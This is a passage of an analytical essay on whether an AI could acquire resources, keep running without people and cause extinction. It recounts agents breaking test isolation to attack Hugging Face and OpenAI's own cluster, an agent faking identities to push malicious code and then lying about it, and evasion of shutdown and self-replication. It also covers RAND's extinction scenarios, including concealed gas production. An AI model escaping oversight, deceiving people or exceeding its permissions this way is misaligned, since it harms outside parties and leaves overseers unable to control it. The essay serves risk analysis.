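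Ownership may be the largest thing the shop tests leave out when it comes to an AI with a destructive goal. Astra ends the year with $15,515 but can't spend any of it afterwards. If Luna ever makes a profit, the money will belong to Andon Labs, which holds the lease, employs the staff and can cancel the card. Anthropic writes that more autonomous AIs may in the longer term have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. To keep savings of its own, an AI would have to hide some of the takings from its owners or find a person or company to hold the money. The shop tests don't measure how well a model could do that, or how quickly the owners would notice.

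An AI could avoid its owners' accounts by taking what it needed from outsiders. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI gained unauthorized access to another company's computers.

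## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. This happened during a test in which they were supposed to work alone and without the internet.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed account of the attack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

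OpenAI limited the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from their report, though METR says it knows of no important cut that the report doesn't mention. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

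### How the attack unfolded

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

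About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do. The measures meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices a message board and forbidden internet access, but the people who handle the July outage don't learn how serious this is. |
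| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases their messages, and restarts its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board. |
| 9 July | Agents start looking for a way into Hugging Face. |
| 11 July | The attack begins in earnest, and hundreds of agents join within hours. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment, and the attack weakens. |
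| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement. |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some login details to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

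### Whose computers the agents ran on

OpenAI supplied the computing power. It launched tens of thousands of agents with budgets of different sizes, and many ran for days. The agents pooled these budgets to get more out of them. PHASEONE10841, as the agent that started the message board called itself, was working on an impossible task when a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the second agent and let it take over the research.

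At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including several that were directing the attack. By early that morning, all eleven main coordinators that METR identified had stopped. METR doesn't know why but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of computing power probably explains much of the fall, but it may not explain all of it, because the attack had also produced nothing useful to the agents by then.

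Other agents continued, and between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A later group of agents found the message board and adopted methods the first group had invented, so their organisation's records outlasted the agents that wrote them. OpenAI then began stopping the remaining ExploitGym runs and restricted access to the research model.

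The agents therefore depended completely on a resource that OpenAI could withdraw, but this dependence offered little protection while OpenAI didn't know what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI thinks that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the attack.

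The agents also gained control of a computing sandbox that another company's customer had rented. They used it to reach the internet more easily and as a base for the attack. The agents themselves still ran on OpenAI's computers.

### How the agents divided the work

Some agents began to act as managers, though nobody had appointed them. PHASEONE10841's successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to this successor. Once the attack began, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned the rest to separate "lanes".

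The board helped limit control loss, because agents could read instructions in their original wording. But there was soon too much to read, so two agents separately invented mailboxes, where others could leave messages for a particular agent, and the idea spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

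Agents could also claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded its own copy. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. One agent complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

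The agents gave up a surprising amount for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. When several hesitated, fellow agents pressed them to keep their promises. METR didn't notice any agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

This is better evidence for unity of purpose than the small experiments on groups of agents described earlier. But the unity may have come partly from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks and believes that the habit spread to situations where it had forbidden them to communicate.

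The group also had no informers. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. Aum Shinrikyo had feared that outside experts would betray it, but hundreds of newcomers joined the agents' message board without betraying the group.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack. METR doesn't explain why, so we can't assume that they refused. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined, so at most 53 of the 500 came from that group. Many of the others may have stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to take part.

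A few agents refused. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part. Other copies of the same models saw the same board and joined, and the attack continued after the objectors left. This weakens the hope that if one copy refuses to commit a crime, every copy will refuse.

Agents could also persuade each other to set aside doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to interfere with Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no more right than the first to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as the authorisation it needed.

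METR thinks the group achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability couldn't have, even with much more time. But it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They never reached their main objective of finding a general way to fool ExploitGym's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

### A mistake about the scoring

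That objective came from a misunderstanding of how the tasks were scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any of their tasks. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had found the flag in the intended way.

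The agents spent days trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist, and broke into another company's systems in the process. OpenAI says none of this improved the agents' scores.

More thinking would not have exposed the mistake, because the paper supported the agents' belief. Submitting the flag and looking at the score would have settled the question, but an agent's run ended when it submitted, so it couldn't tell the others what had happened. Volunteers near the end of their runs tried to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after those runs ended. One attempt revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer, but this didn't answer the question, and the agents still had several theories that fitted what they could see.

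They were also too quick to find patterns. Their virtual machines sometimes reset without warning, and one agent used very little data to announce when the next wave of resets would come, which turned out to be wrong. Another agent later persuaded other agents to speed up their plans because it expected a wave, which didn't arrive when predicted.

Missing information made the agents more dangerous at Hugging Face, because they would have had much less reason to attack if they had known how the scorer worked. People who doubt that AI could take over usually expect missing information to hold it back.

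### Taking without paying

The agents apparently needed no money. OpenAI paid for the computers they ran on, and they took the rest, including the use of other people's accounts and the rented sandbox. They mostly helped each other without asking for anything back, but METR found a few trades. For example, one agent offered to watch over another's files if the other would do the same for it.

The agents would have struggled to pay for all this out of their own earnings. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI just to analyse the records. That is about 26 times what the best-performing AI had after a year of running a simulated vending machine.

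The attack supports the claim that an AI could take what it needs instead of buying it, at least when it needs data or access to computers. It is little evidence that an AI could do the same with steel or machinery. Hugging Face also withdrew the stolen access after about two days, whereas a paying customer could have kept using the service.

### What the agents were after

METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could have more than one:

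| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a model. But the main finding fits the rest of the evidence. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to do harm. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack similarly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

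The agents often recognised they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Some agents still observed limits. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided not to because of the ethical risk. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a third agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person.

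Because of this motive, the attack is evidence about what agents can do, but not about whether they would pursue a destructive goal. The third row of the table gives some support to the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose, since two thirds of the agents were interested in infrastructure or login details in general while trying to pass a test. But wanting access to a server is much less extreme than being willing to disempower humanity. Agents that objected to an unwanted email might have objected much more strongly to killing people. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done anything worse.

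The agents' motive also makes it harder to judge how well people could stop an AI that meant harm. These agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. An agent with a destructive goal would have more reason to hide from its developers and to look for computers outside the developers' control.

However, the test conditions made an attack more likely than in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT.

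### The maintainer who said no

Before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had its own incident two weeks after the attack. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of their 43 runs, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of their 35 runs.

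AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, so it researched them, invented several identities and used these to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When a member of the public identified the code as malicious, the agent rewrote the history of its changes and claimed it had included the code by accident, according to The Record. It then arranged more fake endorsements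 and timed them to look independent.

The attack on Hugging Face went ahead without anyone's consent, whereas this plan needed one person to agree and failed when that person refused. Making many claims quickly, as the AI did in the persuasion experiments, is less useful against a maintainer, who can ignore the claims and inspect the code.

One refusal doesn't show that most people would refuse, though. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The technical paper Willison quotes also acknowledges that it is unclear how far the model understood it was dealing with real people.

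AISI's agents cooperated too, although each was working on its own run. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. OpenAI took longer to discover what its agents were doing, but could also shut them down once it knew. To survive such a shutdown, an AI would need computers that people couldn't switch off, and a supply of electricity and spare parts to keep them running.

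## Keeping AI running without people: chips, electricity and machines

A language model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. To keep running, it needs processors, memory chips, electricity, cooling, and replacements for parts that wear out. It also needs people or robots to do physical work, because it can't replace a broken fan just by deciding to. Mueller makes the same point about steel.

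AI needs electricity and cooling more urgently than new chips. A server without a battery or generator stops the moment the power fails, and it soon overheats if the cooling fails. Processors wear out more slowly. If 5% failed each year and nobody made any more, half would still work after about 13 years. An AI that lost its supply of new chips but kept its electricity could therefore have years to find a solution.

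### Renting a server

An AI that escaped from its developers wouldn't have to solve these problems at first. It could rent computers, as companies do, and leave the owner to pay for electricity and replace broken fans. If it needed one server with eight processors, at $2 an hour for each, the rent would be $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra's profit from a year of running a simulated vending machine, about $15,000, would cover 39 days.

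Such an AI could spread only if each copy earned more than its rent. If each server brought in $210,000 a year, the surplus would cover the rent on 50% more servers, and the number of copies would double in under two years. If each brought in $130,000, the AI would slowly run out of money. Growth would slow once the copies competed for the same customers, or for the same victims if they made their money by fraud.

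The AI would also need the skills to copy itself onto a new computer and stay there. AISI, a British institute, tracks these skills because a model would need them to escape human control. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

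AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the skills were improving only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI uses simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible, and it tests the steps separately. A model that fails some steps probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them. If replication took five steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would succeed about 8% of the time. It could keep trying, but each failure would give someone a chance to notice.

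Those results are from 2025, and newer models are probably better at this. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show how much better, because the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers.

An AI that rents computing power still depends on the people who run the data centre, the power station and the chip factories. This hardly matters if its only goal is money. But if its plan would kill those people, it first has to find a way to keep these facilities running without them.

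### Everything behind the server

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would also be killing themselves.

At first the AIs would only have to keep existing equipment working, with robots maintaining the power supply and the buildings. By writing more efficient software, they could make more copies of themselves for a while and manage with fewer chips as old ones failed. Eventually they would need new hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods the AIs would have to replace materials that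 ran out and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra expands on this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI. She guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain, count these people properly, and track how the number changes.

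Chip factories may be the hardest part to replace. AI companies rely heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, even when they design their own chips, and Cotra says it isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of employees know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

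A captured chip factory is useful only if its staff keep coming to work or something else knows what they know. Having so much chip production in one place may therefore not make things as easy for an AI as the Inca capital did for Pizarro.

Cotra has two answers to Lee. The first is that companies could train AI to do the factory workers' tasks because automating them would be profitable, so the AI would learn the tacit knowledge while the workers were still there. The second is that future AI might learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer is more convincing because the AI wouldn't have to rediscover decades of practical experience after the experts had gone, but it depends on the experts' employers cooperating.

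### What robots could do in 2026

An AI could have all this knowledge and still be unable to replace a part. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed what robots could do without human control as of February 2026. Robots were already delivering food in several cities, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting remote equipment. They were much worse at handling objects, except in places designed around robots.

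One of the tasks was connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, which is close to what an AI would need for its own repairs. No robot had attempted the whole job. Robots had plugged cables into ports on the outside of a computer, and the battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoid robots plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But robots still could not do this inside a cramped case, where they could hardly see. Assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture was further off. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing.

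Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this a lesser obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, it would do about as much in that time as a person does in five hours. They think the main obstacle is transfer, which means coping with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. A robot that had learned to unlock one door hadn't shown that it could unlock another. This would be a serious weakness in a world without people, because nobody could retrain the robots when something unexpected broke.

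Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, because human hands have a very fine sense of touch and a human body can work for decades with only food, rest and occasional medical care.

The history of remote-controlled machines supports Cotra. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later for surgery and underwater construction. People with simple two-fingered prosthetic hooks have farmed and welded. A capable mind can evidently do a lot with clumsy hands.

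That doesn't answer Lee's point about durability. The number of working robots is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If they last five years, that rate sustains about 80,000. If each robot's elbow motor fails after a week and nobody can repair it, the same rate sustains about 300.

Lee also distrusts impressive prototypes because of his experience with Starship's delivery robots. Six years earlier, he saw them carrying lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profits all played a part.

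### How fast factories could make more

The figure of 16,000 comes from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, who estimate how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
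| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would be making about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because doubling is easy from a tiny base and most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing. Manufacturers' targets aren't much more reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics had a factory that could make over 10,000 robots a year but expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025.

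Denain and Rivière found that the first part to run out would be the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories make about 3 million of one important kind each year, and a humanoid needs about six of them. Even if humanoid makers got the entire supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras and batteries are much less scarce.

Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, so manufacturers could expand production. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they exclude robots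 that build other robots.

If 10 million humanoids were made each year and each lasted five years, the world would eventually have 50 million, which is in the range of Cotra's guess of how many people sustain AI today. So a machine workforce that size by the mid-2030s isn't absurd, but it depends on a leap in ability in the next year or two and on robots that last for years.

Robot prices would probably fall as production grew. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 and thinks it reasonable to expect a 20% fall each time production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $11,000.

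### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder asks what would happen after robots could do all the work, including building robots. He uses input–output tables, which are US government records of what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining is needed to make it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy described this way, if it reinvests everything it produces.

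Today such an expansion would soon run out of workers, because we can't manufacture more of them. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. A fully automated economy could instead grow faster by using its output to build more factories and the robots to staff them.

| Binder's case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, with American production methods of 2017 | About 1 year |
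| The same, allowing for construction time | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes to people | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Electricity generation at the start of the build-out | About 4 years, then about 2 |

The result requires no new science and very little substitution. The tables fix the proportions of each industry's inputs, so the elasticity of substitution within an industry is zero. That is the worst case for AI, because greater intelligence can't reduce the amount of steel an industry needs per unit of output. Output still grows quickly because the economy produces more steel. This supports the reply from Bayesian Investor and others that low elasticities matter much less once machines can supply the missing inputs.

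Binder assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost and can therefore run robots well enough to do the physical part. His growth rates are not evidence of whether or when that will happen. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, objected similarly that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

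He is also optimistic about how soon robots would pay for themselves. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At a third of human speed it would take four months, and at a tenth it would take 14 months, not counting repairs. Even the slower robots would be very good investments, so slowness alone wouldn't discourage buyers for long.

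He also responds to the point that some tasks resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. But that larger economy would still stop if the people left. Rapid growth could therefore come long before self-sufficiency, so we can't infer from a short doubling time when AI could survive without us.

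Sustained growth would eventually meet physical limits. Output that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* identifies waste heat as the hardest limit to engineer around. A large enough machine economy would give off more heat than the Earth can radiate into space, making the planet uninhabitable for people and other animals. An AI that wanted only to keep expanding such an economy would have a destructive goal, regardless of its attitude toward people.

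### When could it happen?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

They disagree more about what robots will be able to do than about AI's cognitive abilities. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Both would change their minds given enough evidence about the number, cost and quality of robots over the next few years.

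Cotra's second reason for her shorter forecast is that a superintelligence might do without robots by directing laboratory research on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take decades. This route relies on new technology that would need a great many tests, and people would have to supply the laboratory. The possibility is a reason not to be certain of Lee's timetable, but there is little evidence for predicting when such machines could be built.

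AIs could also still need people, but fewer of them. Cotra imagines workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them, so they don't need expertise of their own. Lee agrees that this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. People would still have to climb telephone poles, and a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person in Chile. The number matters because an AI might be able to bribe or coerce a thousand people, but tens of millions could hardly all take part in a plot. Most of them wouldn't have to know about one, however, if the AI was paying them to do ordinary jobs.

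### Who controls the computers

People also depend on supplies from others, but a person who is cut off can look for food and may last for weeks, while an AI without computing power stops at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes using AIs' dependence on computing power to make them obey the law. It starts from the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that AI agents need resources for any long-term goal and computing power to run at all.

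One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. An A-corp that harmed someone could lose the resources its AI managers needed for their own goals, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it. They would also have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would run out of money and computing power and shut down.

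This is a sensible way to influence AIs that hold their resources openly. It works less well on an AI that runs on stolen computers or expects to be beyond the reach of any court by the time anybody sues. Under the proposal, an A-corp could also own property in its own name, whereas Luna, the AI shop manager, now needs Andon Labs to hold its lease and employ its staff. The risk of losing property might deter an AI, but owning it would also give the AI more resources to use if it isn't deterred.

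Cutting off an AI's computing power works only if people know that it is misbehaving and where it is running. In July 2026, OpenAI was slow to discover that an AI was misbehaving. An AI with copies at several computing providers would be especially hard to remove. If ten providers each had an independent 90% chance of finding and deleting the copy on their machines, the chance of deleting all ten would be about 35%.

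People also have to be willing to switch the AI off, which is easy when it runs an office fridge. If it runs a country's hospitals and power stations, people depend on it as much as it depends on them, and a shutdown could lead to deaths.

### Handing it over because it pays

An AI that doesn't steal has only what people give it. This limit is unreliable because people may give AI control of nearly everything, one profitable decision at a time. For example, AI wouldn't need to steal a steelworks if the owners had already put AI in charge of it.

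Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Binder makes a similar argument about countries. If one country bans the robots, a neighbour that allows them collects the profits and soon has a much larger industrial base. Any ban would therefore have to cover every country, and countries would always be tempted to break it.

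Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the same pressure. She says whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages, and could start with unskilled workers whom the AI coaches by phone. Kokotajlo expects this to end by default in human extinction. Cotra cites *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, as an example where the AI also secretly manipulates people into building what it needs.

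All this is a strong reply to the argument from dependence, because it removes the need for an AI to acquire anything by force, but it doesn't quite lead to self-sufficiency. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, since a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid that can also fetch its own parts. A factory that replaces 990 of its 1,000 workers has saved 99% of its wage bill. Replacing the last ten would save very little and might be the hardest part, so companies would have little financial reason to do it.

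That reason would get stronger if general-purpose robots, which Cotra expects to take over the remaining tasks, became so cheap that replacing the last ten workers cost almost nothing. A government might also pay to remove them if it feared strikes or wanted weapons factories that could run through a war. Binder worries about such governments because full automation would end their need for citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has always given citizens some hold over their rulers. Full automation would weaken people's hold over AI in the same way.

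Even a fully automated economy might not act as a single agent. Grace imagines some AIs trying to make Walmart profitable while others direct traffic or try to win elections for the Democrats. They make plans and forecasts, but none tries to take over everything. If different AIs like these ran the mines, chip factories and power stations, an AI with a destructive goal would have to win over or defeat the others before it could count on their output. Copies of one model might cooperate much more readily, as OpenAI's agents did.

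There may be no clear moment when people stop being necessary. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how hard the remaining people would be to replace. An AI might not be sure either. If it killed people too early, its power stations would eventually fail with nobody left to repair them.

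## RAND's three extinction scenarios and the lower bar of taking control

An AI that could manage without people would still have to kill every one of them to make humanity extinct. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American think tank, examine how an AI might do this and whether it could succeed, but not whether it would want to.

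RAND's researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Then they looked for one that would disprove it. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the scenario had to leave nobody alive, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count.

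### Why the last 0.01% matters

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be far worse than anything in recorded history, yet more than 800,000 people would survive it. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the numbers look like this:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
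| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

The survivors would also be hard to find. If 820,000 people lived in groups of about 50, they would form about 16,000 groups. An attacker that found and killed 99% of the groups would still leave about 8,000 people alive.

But survivors might die out later. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped people out if they had happened today.

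### Warheads, diseases and greenhouse gases

The team chose three threats that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Of the three scenarios, RAND found nuclear war the least likely to cause human extinction. The report considers three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in the decision, an AI could deceive the people who make it, or an AI could break into the control systems. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland.

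The size of the stockpile sets the limit here. Even an AI that was very good at deceiving presidents would have only 12,000 warheads. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees that today's weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, but The Debrief quotes him as saying that a country could plausibly build an arsenal that would. So this limit depends on what governments choose to build.

The team took pandemics more seriously. It thought engineered diseases could in principle kill nearly everyone they infected. The hardest part would be reaching the communities that cut themselves off. By then, the people who maintain the AI's power stations and computers would be dying too, so the AI would need robots or another way to act in the physical world without them. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but didn't rule it out.

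Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, but the plastics industry is enormous and highly visible. An AI would have to organise production on a similar scale and hide its purpose from inspectors and governments until it was too late to stop.

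Concealment is therefore the main constraint on this plan. An AI might hire chemical workers without telling them the purpose of their work, much as Aum Shinrikyo seems to have kept its purpose from ordinary members. Hiding the gas would be harder once it was released.

The report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis. It adds that AI's contribution is unclear, since people could build the same factories. The report also acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, which would make each method's shortcomings matter less.

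### When destruction is harder than construction

One of the main exemption claims holds that destroying things takes fewer resources than building them. That is true of a system in which every part is necessary. Suppose a power grid has ten essential parts and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each. The chance of breaking at least one, and so of causing a blackout, is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

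Humanity isn't like that, because one community can survive without the others. If there were only ten communities and an attacker had the same 10% chance against each, the chance of destroying all ten would be

0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Even with a 90% chance of success against each community, the attacker would fail about two times in three. So the claim works much better as an argument about blackouts or the collapse of a government than about extinction.

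The second calculation assumes that each community's fate is independent of the others', which helps explain the team's verdicts. A warhead destroys one place. A disease spreads by itself, but isolation can stop it. A hotter atmosphere reaches everybody, so being spread out no longer protects them. But to heat the atmosphere, the attacker would first have to build and run an industry, so this kind of destruction would need many of the same inputs as construction.

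### Four things the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection for long enough;
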